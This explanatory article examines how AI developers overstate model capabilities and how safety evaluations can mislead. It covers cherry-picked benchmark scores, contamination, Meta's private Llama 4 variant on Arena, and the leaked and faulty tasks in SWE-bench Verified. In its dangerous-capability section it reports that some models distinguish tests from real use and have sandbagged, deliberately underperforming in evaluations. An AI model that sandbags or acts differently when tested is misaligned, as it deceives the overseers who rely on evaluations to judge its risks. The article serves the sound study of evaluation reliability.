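# Exaggerated claims about AI capabilities and the credibility of safety evaluations

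## How claims about AI systems are made and tested

Most of what the public learns about the abilities of an artificial intelligence (AI) system comes from the company that built it. When a developer such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic releases a model (the trained program behind a chatbot or coding assistant), it publishes test scores, demonstrations and often a report on the model's dangers. Customers rely on these claims to choose products, and governments use them when deciding which models need rules.

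Some public statements about AI systems have gone further than the evidence supports. These are overclaims, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. Intent is hard to establish and often irrelevant. Measuring a model is difficult even for specialists, as the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan noted in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024), and an honest mistake misinforms readers as much as a lie would.

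### From a test to an announcement

People usually support claims about a model's abilities with benchmark results. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so it can be used to compare models. Some benchmarks consist of exam questions, while others set programming tasks for an agent, a model that works through many steps with software tools. The developer decides which benchmarks to run, writes the prompts, supplies the tools and sets the computing budget. It then publishes selected results in a launch post and a fuller account in a system card, a report on the model's abilities, its risks and the tests run on it.

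Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of a single model with different safeguards, illustrates how many decisions affect a benchmark score. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, while the figures for rival models came mostly from the rivals' own reports or from public leaderboards. Its standard set-up used maximum reasoning effort and averaged the results of five attempts. On ProgramBench, where an agent has to rebuild a program from its compiled form, Anthropic dropped 34 of the 200 tasks because the original program failed too many of the hidden checks. On CritPt, a set of 71 problems in theoretical physics, experts corrected 31 problem statements that were ambiguous, incomplete or mistyped. Both changes are sensible and Anthropic disclosed them, but they mean that its scores are not directly comparable with scores on the published versions.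 Anthropic also reported a result that was unfavourable to the new model, which scored 2.6 points below its predecessor on the main set of FrontierCode, a coding benchmark.

The research group Epoch AI has measured how much such choices can change a result. For agents, the largest factor within the tester's control is the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding problems, changing only the scaffold shifted the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 by up to 11% and that of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15%. Prompts matter less on plain question-and-answer tests. Epoch AI ran an open OpenAI model on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, under several prompts and settings, and got averages from 74% to 80%. Noise could explain that spread. For a model with a true accuracy of 77%, the standard error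 on 198 questions is √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198), or about 3 percentage points, so luck in the choice of questions can put a score off by six points.

It can be unclear which system a score describes. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article in the newsletter The Batch, described outside testers' attempts to measure Claude Fable 5, an earlier model whose filters blocked many questions about biology and cybersecurity. The testing company Vals AI recorded 93.18% on GPQA Diamond when a weaker Anthropic model answered the blocked questions as a fallback, and 55.56% when each refusal counted as a failure. Neither figure is wrong, because customers get the first result with the fallback switched on and something closer to the second without it.

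Developers seem not to have used this freedom to inflate their scores on at least one test. Epoch AI compared the published GPQA Diamond scores of eight leading models from 2023 to 2025 with its own runs and found no statistically significant differences; the widest gap was 2.8 points. The check covered only one benchmark and one model per developer, and with standard errors of two to three points it would have missed slight inflation. Still, the result is a reason to look for exaggeration elsewhere, in which scores developers choose to show and what they say those scores mean.

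### Where the exaggeration comes in

A selected score is an accurate result that a developer has picked, or produced under favourable conditions, because it makes its model look good. Chan's example is the launch of OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2024. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, with a prompt that had it reason step by step. The rival models in the comparison were tested without such a prompt. Under the same conditions as its rivals, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. The caption mentioned the prompting, but only a reader who knew the field well would have seen that it wasn't used for the rivals.

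Contamination occurs when a benchmark's questions or answers appear in a model's training data. The model can then recall answers it would not have worked out, which raises its score without improving its ability. This can happen without cheating, because developers train on text from the internet, where many benchmarks are published. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on mathematics problems from papers posted in June 2026, the month the model's training data ended, and said it could not rule out some overlap.

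A staged demonstration makes an AI system look more capable than it is through editing, unseen human help or a careful choice of task. Videos of demonstrations have no scoring rule and usually show no failures, so viewers can check very little.

The fourth form, describing a narrow result as a broad ability, can occur even when the test is sound, and it is close to normal practice. According to Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were general capabilities, so they describe a model that scores well on mathematics problems as one that can reason mathematically.

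*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from Stanford University, offers officials three questions for catching exaggerated claims: what exactly is the developer claiming, what did it test, and do the two match? Answering the first includes deciding whether the claim concerns something a test can measure directly, such as accuracy in arithmetic, or an abstraction that it can't, such as intelligence.

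Their worked example is GPQA, the full set of 448 questions from which the Diamond subset comes. The questions are multiple-choice and cover biology, physics and chemistry, and experts with doctorates get only 65% of them right. If a model scores well, its developer might claim that it can accurately answer specialised, graduate-level multiple-choice questions in those three sciences. Salaudeen and colleagues judge that GPQA mostly supports this claim, since experts curated the questions and they resemble real graduate assessments. A broader claim is that the model can answer graduate-level questions across specialised scientific fields. This needs further evidence, because GPQA leaves out medicine, engineering and open-ended questions. The broadest claim is that the model has a general ability to reason. Supporting it would require showing that GPQA scores correlate with results on other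 established reasoning tests and carry over to tasks outside science, such as logical puzzles or philosophical argument. Salaudeen and colleagues find this claim largely unsupported.

The score is the same in all three cases, and only the claim based on it differs. The gradings are the brief's own and openly subjective. An unsupported claim may also be true, since a model that does well on GPQA may reason well about much else. The framework can be used to assess only whether a developer's evidence supports the published claim.

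### How sound the tests are

Answering the three questions requires knowing what a benchmark tests, which is often unclear. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the largest survey of this problem. It studies construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence about the ability it supposedly measures. The team began with 46,114 papers from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, narrowed them by keyword and automated screening, and had 29 expert reviewers examine the 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models.

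About 78% of the papers defined the ability in question, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, with many competing meanings or no clear one. ("Harmlessness" is a typical example.) Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the rest cannot tell a real lead from noise. Just 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

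These figures describe academic benchmarks up to 2024. Bean and colleagues note that their method excludes tests that companies release without peer review, and several of the benchmarks in the 2026 launch posts are newer than the survey. Reviewers also had to make judgment calls, and their agreement was moderate when two of them coded the same paper. These limitations don't undermine the 16% figure, which involves little interpretation.

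The broadest assessment of contamination is the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. They found that many models may have been trained on data from the benchmarks used to test them, that this can inflate scores, and that most developers neither track nor disclose it. They give no general figure for the inflation, and people outside the companies could not easily estimate one without disclosure. Writing new test problems is one partial check. Bean and colleagues discuss GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school mathematics problems that they consider broadly valid. When researchers wrote new problems of the same kind, models did significantly worse on them, probably because some models had been trained on the originals.

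The standard remedy is a held-out test, whose tasks are kept from the public and from developers so that no model can have trained on them. It works best when run by a third-party evaluator that neither built nor sells the model. The need for secrecy can also prevent testing. The ARC Prize Foundation, which keeps a private set of reasoning puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic required all users to let it store their prompts for 30 days.

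A clean, well-designed test can miss problems that appear in use. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. The warm models' benchmark scores barely differed from those of more reliable models.

### Testing for danger

Developers also run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help someone cause serious harm, for example through a cyberattack or a biological weapon. They use the results to judge whether the model has crossed thresholds set in advance. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known weapon, and the higher one if it could replace the rare experts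 whose skill is the limiting factor in developing new weapons. In September 2026 Anthropic said, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had crossed the lower threshold but not the higher one.

The results of capability tests depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into prompts, tools and computing budget to bring out a model's best performance. A success proves that the model has the ability, but a failure may show only that the testers stopped too early. If a model completes a harmful task in 2% of attempts, a single trial will almost certainly find nothing. The chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.02)^k, which reaches 87% at a hundred attempts, and an attacker can make that many. Bean and colleagues mention a case in which repeated trials turned up rare successes on tasks that the models usually failed.

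Refusals also make capabilities harder to measure, because a model that declines a task looks much like one that cannot do it. Developers therefore run some of these tests on a version without safeguards. A newer worry is that a model may deliberately underperform, which is known as sandbagging. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, and that some have sandbagged in experimental evaluations.

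Developers also have to judge how to interpret ambiguous results. When OpenAI studied whether GPT-4 helped people plan a biological attack, it split the task into five stages and reported no statistically significant effect. Access to GPT-4 had improved experts' performance at all five stages and students' at three, and Chan argued that the combined improvement was significant. OpenAI had applied a correction meant for separate hypotheses, which made the threshold for significance five times as strict and the headline result more reassuring. The correction is standard, but an attacker has to complete every stage, so the combined result seems more relevant.

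### One developer, two kinds of claim

A developer selling a model benefits from showing how much it can do, so it has a strong incentive to draw out the model's full capabilities in testing. When the developer seeks permission to release the same model, under its own rules or from a government, a finding of danger hurts its business. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and these typically commit them to measures such as restricted access once a model passes a threshold. Bengio and colleagues add that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors. Claims about a model's usefulness and its danger often concern the same skill, such as finding software flaws, which can help both security teams and thieves.

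These incentives suggest that developers will exaggerate what their models can do and play down the dangers. Critics say a warning can also serve as an advertisement, since a model too dangerous to release freely must be powerful. The launch post for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 promoted the model and warned about it within a few lines. Anthropic called it "state-of-the-art on nearly all tested benchmarks", warned that without safeguards people could misuse it to cause serious damage, and gave the price, $10 per million input tokens (fragments of words). However, Anthropic also diverted most biology and chemistry questions to a weaker model and acknowledged that its filters would frustrate some users, which a company seeking only publicity would not have needed to do.

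Many outsiders who cannot rerun the tests apply a credibility discount, giving a claim less weight because of the speaker's record or interests. They might discount a developer's claims after an inflated benchmark score or a false alarm, meaning a warning of danger that does not materialize. The important question for safety is whether distrust of one kind of claim spreads to the other. If a company has exaggerated what its models can do, officials may not believe it, or the evaluators who work with it, even when the evidence of danger is real. Warnings that come to nothing may also lead people to doubt the company's test scores.

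## Llama 4: a special version entered on a public leaderboard

On 5 April 2025, Meta released two models from its new Llama 4 family, Scout and Maverick, for anyone to download. The launch post compared them with rival models on many benchmarks. Its most striking figure was Maverick's score of 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard, since renamed Arena, where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the one they prefer. According to Gizmodo's *Meta Cheated on AI Benchmarks*, that score put Maverick in second place, just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and just above OpenAI's GPT-4o.

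Meta credited the score to "an experimental chat version" of Maverick in the same sentence that reported it, according to the wording that the programmer Simon Willison copied to his blog. Meta did not mention that this version was missing from the download.

The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that several testers soon found Maverick performing very differently on the leaderboard and elsewhere, even when they used the instructions Meta recommended. Nathan Lambert explained in Interconnects' *Llama 4*, a newsletter article, that the leaderboard entry was a different model, which Meta had not released. Lambert called the results "fake". That goes too far for the score itself, because real people had cast the votes, although for a model nobody could download.

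In a statement on 8 April, reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta's interpretation of the leaderboard's policy "did not match what we expect" and that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the entry to appeal to human voters. Arena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results for outsiders to inspect, promised to update its rules, and added the downloadable Maverick to the leaderboard. *Meta's Maverick AI Falls Short in LM Arena Benchmark Rankings* reports that this version finished well behind the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The news site Skila AI puts it in 32nd place. The drop was large, although the exact rank comes from secondary reports and ranks shift as new models arrive.

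Some critics also accused Meta of training Llama 4 on benchmark questions, which would be contamination. *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, from heise online, reports that Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran generative AI at Meta, flatly denied this. Asked about the leaderboard, Meta said it experimented with all sorts of versions.

In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him more fully, saying that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". This doesn't contradict Al-Dahle, because a company can choose among versions without training any of them on the answers. LeCun's account suggests that the problem reached beyond one leaderboard, though he named no other test.

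LeCun was an imperfect witness. He had said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, and he was leaving to launch his own AI start-up after disagreements over research, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He also said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, "lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. If so, Meta's leadership took the episode more seriously than its public replies suggested.

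### How votes become a rating

A visitor to Arena types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and picks a winner or declares a tie. Arena calls this a battle. Simply counting wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents, so Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that also ranks players in sports and online games. It gives each model a strength, β, and sets the probability that model i beats model j at

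P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(βj − βi))

Arena's software finds the strengths that best fit all the recorded votes. It then converts each strength into a rating, R = 1000 + (400 / ln 10) × β. In terms of ratings, the expected win rate is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rj − Ri) / 400))

Two models with equal ratings should each win half their battles. A lead of 100 points corresponds to a win rate of 64%, and a lead of 20 points to only 53%. The number 1417 therefore means nothing alone; only the gaps between models do. (Press reports often call these ratings "Elo" scores, after the chess system that Arena used at first.)

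Chance also affects the ratings. When a model faces opponents of equal strength, the standard error of its rating is roughly 347 / √n points after n votes, or 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 points after 3,000.

A rating measures which answers voters prefer, and nobody checks whether those answers are correct. A developer can therefore raise a model's rating by tuning its style. Meta's experimental version was chattier than the downloadable one, and voters evidently liked that. People who use chatbots for conversation may want a chattier model, but voters' preference for it is weak evidence of skill at coding or reasoning.

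### Many private tests, one published score

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tried many other versions before the launch. The paper draws on records of 2 million battles and data on 243 models from 42 developers. Arena removes unreleased models from the records it shares, so the team also collected 5,864 battles directly from the website between January and March 2025, using a script that asked each anonymous model who it was and who had trained it. Arena discards votes when a model reveals its identity, so this should not have affected the rankings.

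The team attributed 27 private models to Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, ten to Google and seven to Amazon. Meta's total rose to 43 when the team included models on Arena's separate leaderboard for tasks with images. The team found no private models from academic laboratories.

These attributions rely on the models' own replies, and a model that calls itself Llama could come from another company that built on Meta's work. Four of the 27 attributions rest on only one or two replies, but 20 of the models identified themselves at least eight times. Arena did not dispute the count in its response to the study.

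Private testing matters because a developer can enter many variants, see all the scores and publish only the best. Suppose Meta's 27 variants were equally good, and luck in the voting gave their measured ratings a standard deviation of 10 points, about what 1,200 votes each would produce. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest of the 27 ratings will on average be two standard deviations, or about 20 points, above the true value, whereas a developer that entered one model would expect no such gain.

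A 20-point difference in score barely changes a model's win rate, but it can change the model's rank on a crowded leaderboard. Singh and colleagues tested this by entering two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small model from the AI company Cohere. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

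The team also simulated developers choosing among variants that differed in quality, and found that testing 20 of them raised the best score by about 50 points. An earlier version of the paper reported a gain of around 100 points from ten variants, and that figure still appears in a summary box in the revised text.

Arena rejected the larger figure, saying the researchers had chosen the spread between variants arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said this gain shrank to zero as new votes came in. It also said that the scores of the identical copies were within each other's margins of error. Arena argued that any substantial gain had to come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model was good.

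Much of this disagreement depends on whether the variants differ. With 50 identical variants and 3,000 votes each, the normal distribution gives a gain of about 14 points, close to Arena's 11. If the 27 variants in the example above have a true spread of 20 points, a value Singh and colleagues use in one illustration, on top of the 10 points of luck, the best measured variant will show a gain of about 45 points. Roughly 36 of those points reflect a real advantage with voters, and 9 are luck.

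So Arena has a point, because most of a large gain would reflect voters' real preference for the chosen variant. But the gain is still a poor basis for comparing that developer with one that entered a single model. Collecting new votes removes the effect of luck on the variant's score, but the developer still benefits from having had 27 tries. The new votes also measure the product's quality only if the developer releases the winning variant, which Meta did not do.

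### Who had access

Singh and colleagues also accused Arena of having an unstated policy that favoured a few large companies. Arena answered that any developer could test as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. In April 2024, Willison (2024) quoted a passage from the policy that allowed anonymous tests but did not mention entering many variants at once. Arena promised in its reply to make permission to do so explicit. A small developer could have read the quoted passage without realising that a competitor might enter 27 variants.

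Both sides had something at stake. Many of the study's authors worked for Cohere, which competes with Meta and Google. They disclosed that they began the study after noticing that one of their own models appeared in few battles. Arena pointed out that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. But some of those entries were the study's own experiments, and Cohere had made no private submissions before those experiments.

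Taking part in battles also gives developers data. A company can keep the prompts that visitors send its model, and 7.3% of the prompts in a December 2024 sample appeared again word for word in January. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received 29.7%.

To estimate how much such data might help, the team trained three copies of a small Cohere model on different mixtures. It then compared their answers with an older Llama model's on ArenaHard, 500 difficult prompts from Arena visitors. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of its comparisons, and the copy trained on 70% Arena data won 49.9%. Their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, were 66.5% and 65.9%, so the extra training had made the model much better at producing answers the judge preferred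 without making it more knowledgeable.

Arena objected that the judge in this experiment was another language model, so the result didn't directly measure human votes. The objection is fair, although rankings on ArenaHard correlate closely with Arena's own. The experiment makes it plausible that a developer could raise its rating by training on Arena prompts, but it can't show whether Meta or anyone else did so, or how much they gained.

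### What the entry broke

Meta's entry does not seem to have broken any rule against customised models. heise online noted that Arena did not specifically forbid them, and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. In its reply to the study, Arena said it had always published results only for publicly available models. By that standard, the experimental Maverick should not have been on the leaderboard. But Arena controlled the listing, and it complained that Meta's labelling was unclear.

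Meta's announcement overclaimed. It used the score to support a statement that Maverick offered the best performance for its cost, but the score came from a model that customers could not obtain. The claim fails the last of the three questions that Salaudeen and colleagues propose for checking a claim, because the model Meta tested did not match the one it was promoting. The announcement accurately called the tested model an "experimental chat version", but readers had to know a good deal about model releases to see that this undercut the claim.

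*The Llama 4 Herd*, an independent survey from January 2026, sensibly classes the 1417 figure as a marketing claim and keeps it apart from the benchmark tables in Meta's model card, the technical description that accompanies a release. The launch post did not separate the two. Developers can get a similar effect by choosing among benchmarks instead of model versions, a problem that arises again with DeepSeek V4.

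### The leaderboard's rules in 2026

Arena has since closed the loophole that Meta used. Its policy as of October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, restricts the leaderboard to models that the public can use. A developer may have a score listed shortly before release if it confirms in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release and publicly commits to releasing it within two weeks. If the released model differs, Arena removes the entry until it can test the model again. The same requirements appear in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated 30 April 2026.

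Arena has also dealt with part of the selection problem. If a developer tests a model anonymously and later releases it, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. This rule is stricter than Arena's first proposal, which would have applied only to developers testing more than ten models in parallel. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired.

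Arena has not met the researchers' two main demands, which were to publish the score of every variant tested and to cap the number of private variants. They suggested a cap of three at a time. Developers may still test as many variants as Arena has capacity for, receive the results privately and withdraw any of them. Private testing is a large part of the site's work. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counted more than 300 pre-release tests alongside some 400 public models. The rules also do not restrict how a developer may advertise a private result in its own launch post.

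Outsiders may also have less data to audit. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, as amended in mid-2025, promised to share every vote behind the public leaderboard from July 2025. The 2026 versions omit that promise and refer to releasing a fraction of the data collected.

Arena raised money in October 2026 at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Since September 2025 it has sold detailed evaluations to the AI developers whose models it ranks. It has also moved into safety with a new alignment ranking, which measures whether models take actions nobody asked for, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely claim to have finished a task. If developers can test variants privately against that ranking too, the best of 27 will look better behaved than it is, for the same reason that it looks more capable.

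## SWE-bench Verified: a coding test whose answers had leaked

On 23 February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark it had published eighteen months earlier, and asked other developers to stop too. Leading models had seen some of the answers in training, and some of the hardest tasks rejected correct solutions.

### A real bug and a hidden test

Each of the 500 tasks comes from one of twelve open-source projects written in the programming language Python. The projects are on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. For each task, a user had reported a problem there, usually a bug, and a programmer had later fixed it. The model gets the report and the project's code from before the fix, and has to change the code so that the problem disappears.

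A program grades the result by running two sets of tests that are hidden from the model. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The second set passed before and should still pass, which checks that the fix hasn't broken something else. The model gets credit only if every test passes. In one task, a user had complained that Django, a popular tool for building websites, accepted usernames ending in a line break. The original programmer fixed this by replacing one symbol in each of two lines.

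The tests for the bug came with the original fix, so they may reject a different but correct solution. Many tasks in the first SWE-bench, from 2023, had this fault, and many had vague descriptions. To build the Verified version, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept the 500 that passed.

The score soon became a standard figure in launch posts. Four days before OpenAI dropped the test, Willison (2026) noted in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* that AI companies liked to quote SWE-bench results when they announced new models. The best result on the Verified version had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit.

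Even if no answers had leaked, a score of 80% would have supported only a fairly modest claim. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), a review for Epoch AI, noted that engineers had rated 39% of the tasks as less than 15 minutes' work and another 52% as less than an hour's. Nearly half of all the tasks came from one project, Django. A model with a high score could fix small, clearly described bugs in well-known Python projects, which is useful but much less than a software engineer's job requires.

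Passing the tests also didn't guarantee that a project would accept the fix. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, who make those decisions, reviewed AI-written fixes for three of the twelve projects. They would have rejected many that the automatic grader had passed.

### What the audit found

By early 2026 progress on the test had slowed, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) audited the 138 tasks that o3, an older OpenAI model, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each task independently, and another team rechecked every fault the engineers reported.

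The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of these 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49, the tests were too narrow and required details that the description never mentioned. One task was to make a diagram tool read a certain kind of annotation in Python code. The tests tried to load a function called `get_annotation`, so a working solution failed if it gave the function any other name. In another 26 tasks, the tests were too broad and checked for things nobody had asked for. A task from the mathematics library SymPy described one bug, but the original programmer had fixed three at once, and the tests covered all three. The other seven tasks had assorted problems.

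OpenAI's summary describes all 82 tasks as having tests that reject correct solutions, but its breakdown clearly supports this for only 75. The 59.4% is a share of the tasks that o3 had trouble solving, though it is easy to misread as a share of the whole benchmark. The 82 tasks are 16.4% of all 500. The true figure could be somewhat higher, since OpenAI did not audit the other 362, but a task that a model solves repeatedly is unlikely to have tests that reject correct solutions.

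Brand and Denain had reached a much lower estimate eight months earlier. They looked at 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading systems could solve, judged 14 invalid, and put the error rate for the whole benchmark at 5% to 10%. They had meant to be strict, so that 10% would be an upper limit. OpenAI used more reviewers and a larger sample, so its figure is better, but the gap shows how much the estimates depend on what reviewers consider a fair test. Epoch AI's current page on the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, labels it "Flawed" but still gives the old estimate.

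If the 82 faulty tasks were impossible, no model could legitimately score more than 83.6%. Anthropic has since reported 93.9% for one of its models, so that model must have passed at least 51 of them. Some of these tasks may have been solvable, contrary to the reviewers' judgment. The model's training data may also have revealed what the hidden tests required, or the model may have guessed it.

OpenAI had already seen this in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. Those tasks are worth 6.2 points on the benchmark, slightly more than the best score had risen in the previous six months. One of them, from Django, could be passed only with the option `edit_only`, which the task description did not require. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this option around version 4.1.

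### Getting models to recite the answers

To see how far the problem went, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 received the description, original fix and tests for each task, and had 15 turns to draw out details, changing its approach as it went. A separate model judged how much new, task-specific information each answer contained. Because GPT-5 had the solutions and could reveal them in its questions, another judge checked the strongest cases for hints, and staff read the examples that OpenAI published.

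All three models reproduced details of some tasks. Given only the identifier of the Django username task, Gemini produced the corrected pattern and the exact line numbers of the change. GPT-5.2 received part of a bug report about Django needlessly querying its database when the username is missing. A good programmer could guess most of the fix from that excerpt, but GPT-5.2 also included a check for a missing password, which was in the original fix and not in the excerpt.

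The example from Claude is weaker evidence. Claude quoted several lines of code and a comment word for word, but the fix had deleted those lines, so they were already in the project. The question had also told Claude what the change did. Claude's answer proves that it had memorised part of the project, which a model taking the test can read anyway, but not that it had seen the solution.

OpenAI concluded that higher scores no longer reflected meaningful improvements in real-world programming, and increasingly reflected exposure to the test. That goes further than the evidence it published. OpenAI didn't report how many of the 500 tasks each model could recite, and it mentioned evidence that models do better on tasks they have seen but gave no figures. Still, it had good reason to stop using the benchmark, because with the best scores a few points below 83.6%, faulty tests alone would have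 made it hard to tell the leading models apart.

### The replacement

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in much the same way. It had found fewer and milder leaks there with its questioning procedure, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. By the time OpenAI audited that test as well, the best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

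OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an outside audit of the whole set, estimated that 15% to 24% of tasks were unsolvable. Some of the faults are very small. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task that asked for a single space where the hidden test required two.

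Some broken tasks can raise a model's score. The human reviewers found that in 9.4% of SWE-bench Pro tasks, the main fault was a test that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The agents put this at 4.1%. A model's overall score may therefore be too high or too low, and the score alone doesn't show which.

Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that no coding leaderboard deserves trust without a published audit trail. The trail would include leak checks, the tests' hidden requirements and a second score on a cleaner subset of tasks. The second score would have been especially helpful for SWE-bench Verified, because readers could have seen how much of each model's lead came from tasks with known faults.

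### Other ways to detect contamination

If a model recites a long, specific passage, that is strong evidence that it has seen the text, but failing to recite it is weak evidence that it hasn't. A different question might have worked, and a model can benefit from text that it can't repeat exactly.

Another way to check for leaks is to compare a model's scores on problems written before and after its training data ends. A sharp drop on the newer problems, which the model cannot have trained on, suggests that it had seen the older ones. This works for benchmarks that keep adding problems, such as the coding test LiveCodeBench, but not for SWE-bench Verified. Its tasks come from a collection made in October 2023, half of them date from 2020 or earlier, and current models trained on later data.

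The comparison can also mislead if the newer problems differ in difficulty. Brand and Denain mention a related benchmark, SWE-bench Multimodal, where a model did better on tasks created after its cutoff. Contamination would produce the opposite result. There were few such tasks, though, and they may have been easier.

Researchers can also replace an old test's questions with new ones of the same kind and difficulty. GSM1k, from 2024, does this for GSM8K, the school mathematics test on which, as Bean and colleagues noted, models did worse when the questions were new. The method suits arithmetic because people can write new problems to a known standard fairly cheaply.

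A twin needs many questions to reveal a small effect. Suppose a model answers about 80% of the questions correctly on both versions of a test, each with 1,000 questions. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or 1.8 percentage points, so a gap of less than about 3.5 points could easily be luck. With 500 questions in each version, as in a twin of SWE-bench Verified, a gap of less than about 5 points could be.

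Kearns points to studies in which rewording a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, shifted scores drastically. A model may fail the new version because it had memorised the old one, or because its skill is fragile. In either case, the old score overstated what the model could do. A similar comparison can be made with a held-out test that isn't a matched version of the original. A government institute later compared the Chinese model DeepSeek V4's results on SWE-bench Verified with its results on a held-out test.

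Answers can leak during the test too. A project's code normally comes with a record of every change, including the later fix, which an agent with the right tools can look up. Epoch AI deletes the later history and cuts off network access before running SWE-bench Verified. Neither precaution helps if the model learned the fix in training.

### Accident or intent

A developer could contaminate its model just by collecting public code and failing to filter it, so none of this shows that a developer trained on the test deliberately. Developers commonly train on public code, and the twelve projects are among the best known in Python, with their fixes, release notes and discussions all online. Brand and Denain thought it safe to assume that current and future models had probably trained on the projects and even on the bug reports themselves.

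Deliberate training would mean feeding a model the benchmark's own tasks and solutions to raise its score. When a model recites a fix, it is hard to tell whether it was trained this way or only saw the fix on GitHub, because the same fix appears there and in the benchmark's files. Even Gemini's result is ambiguous, because the number in a task's identifier is the number of the original change on GitHub, and Gemini could have learned the connection from Django's public records.

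A more telling check would compare how well a model reproduces the benchmark's 500 fixes and other fixes of similar age and prominence from the same projects. A model trained on GitHub but not on the benchmark should reproduce both about equally well. Much better results on the benchmark's fixes would suggest that the benchmark itself was in the training data. Some benchmark makers also put a canary string, a unique piece of text, in their files to help developers filter them out. A model that can reproduce the string has probably trained on the files or a copy of them.

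Even that could be an accident, since people repost benchmarks and discuss their solutions online. Proving intent would require evidence from inside the company that outsiders rarely see, such as lists of training data, records of what engineers filtered out, or messages between staff. Meta was accused of training Llama 4 on benchmark questions and denied it, and that dispute stalled for the same reason.

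### When the test is meant to measure danger

SWE-bench Verified mattered for safety as well as sales because OpenAI tracks progress in autonomous software engineering under its Preparedness Framework, the rules it uses to judge whether a model has become dangerous. The benchmark is a documented case in which leaked answers and faulty tests affected a measure of an ability that a developer monitors for safety. In its audit of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI warned that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, the arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

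The two faults push a score in opposite directions and can hide each other. Let p be the share of tasks that a model can really solve, f the share with tests that reject correct work, and c the share whose answers it has memorised. If these are independent of one another, and a memorised answer always passes, the expected score is

score = c + (1 − c) × (1 − f) × p

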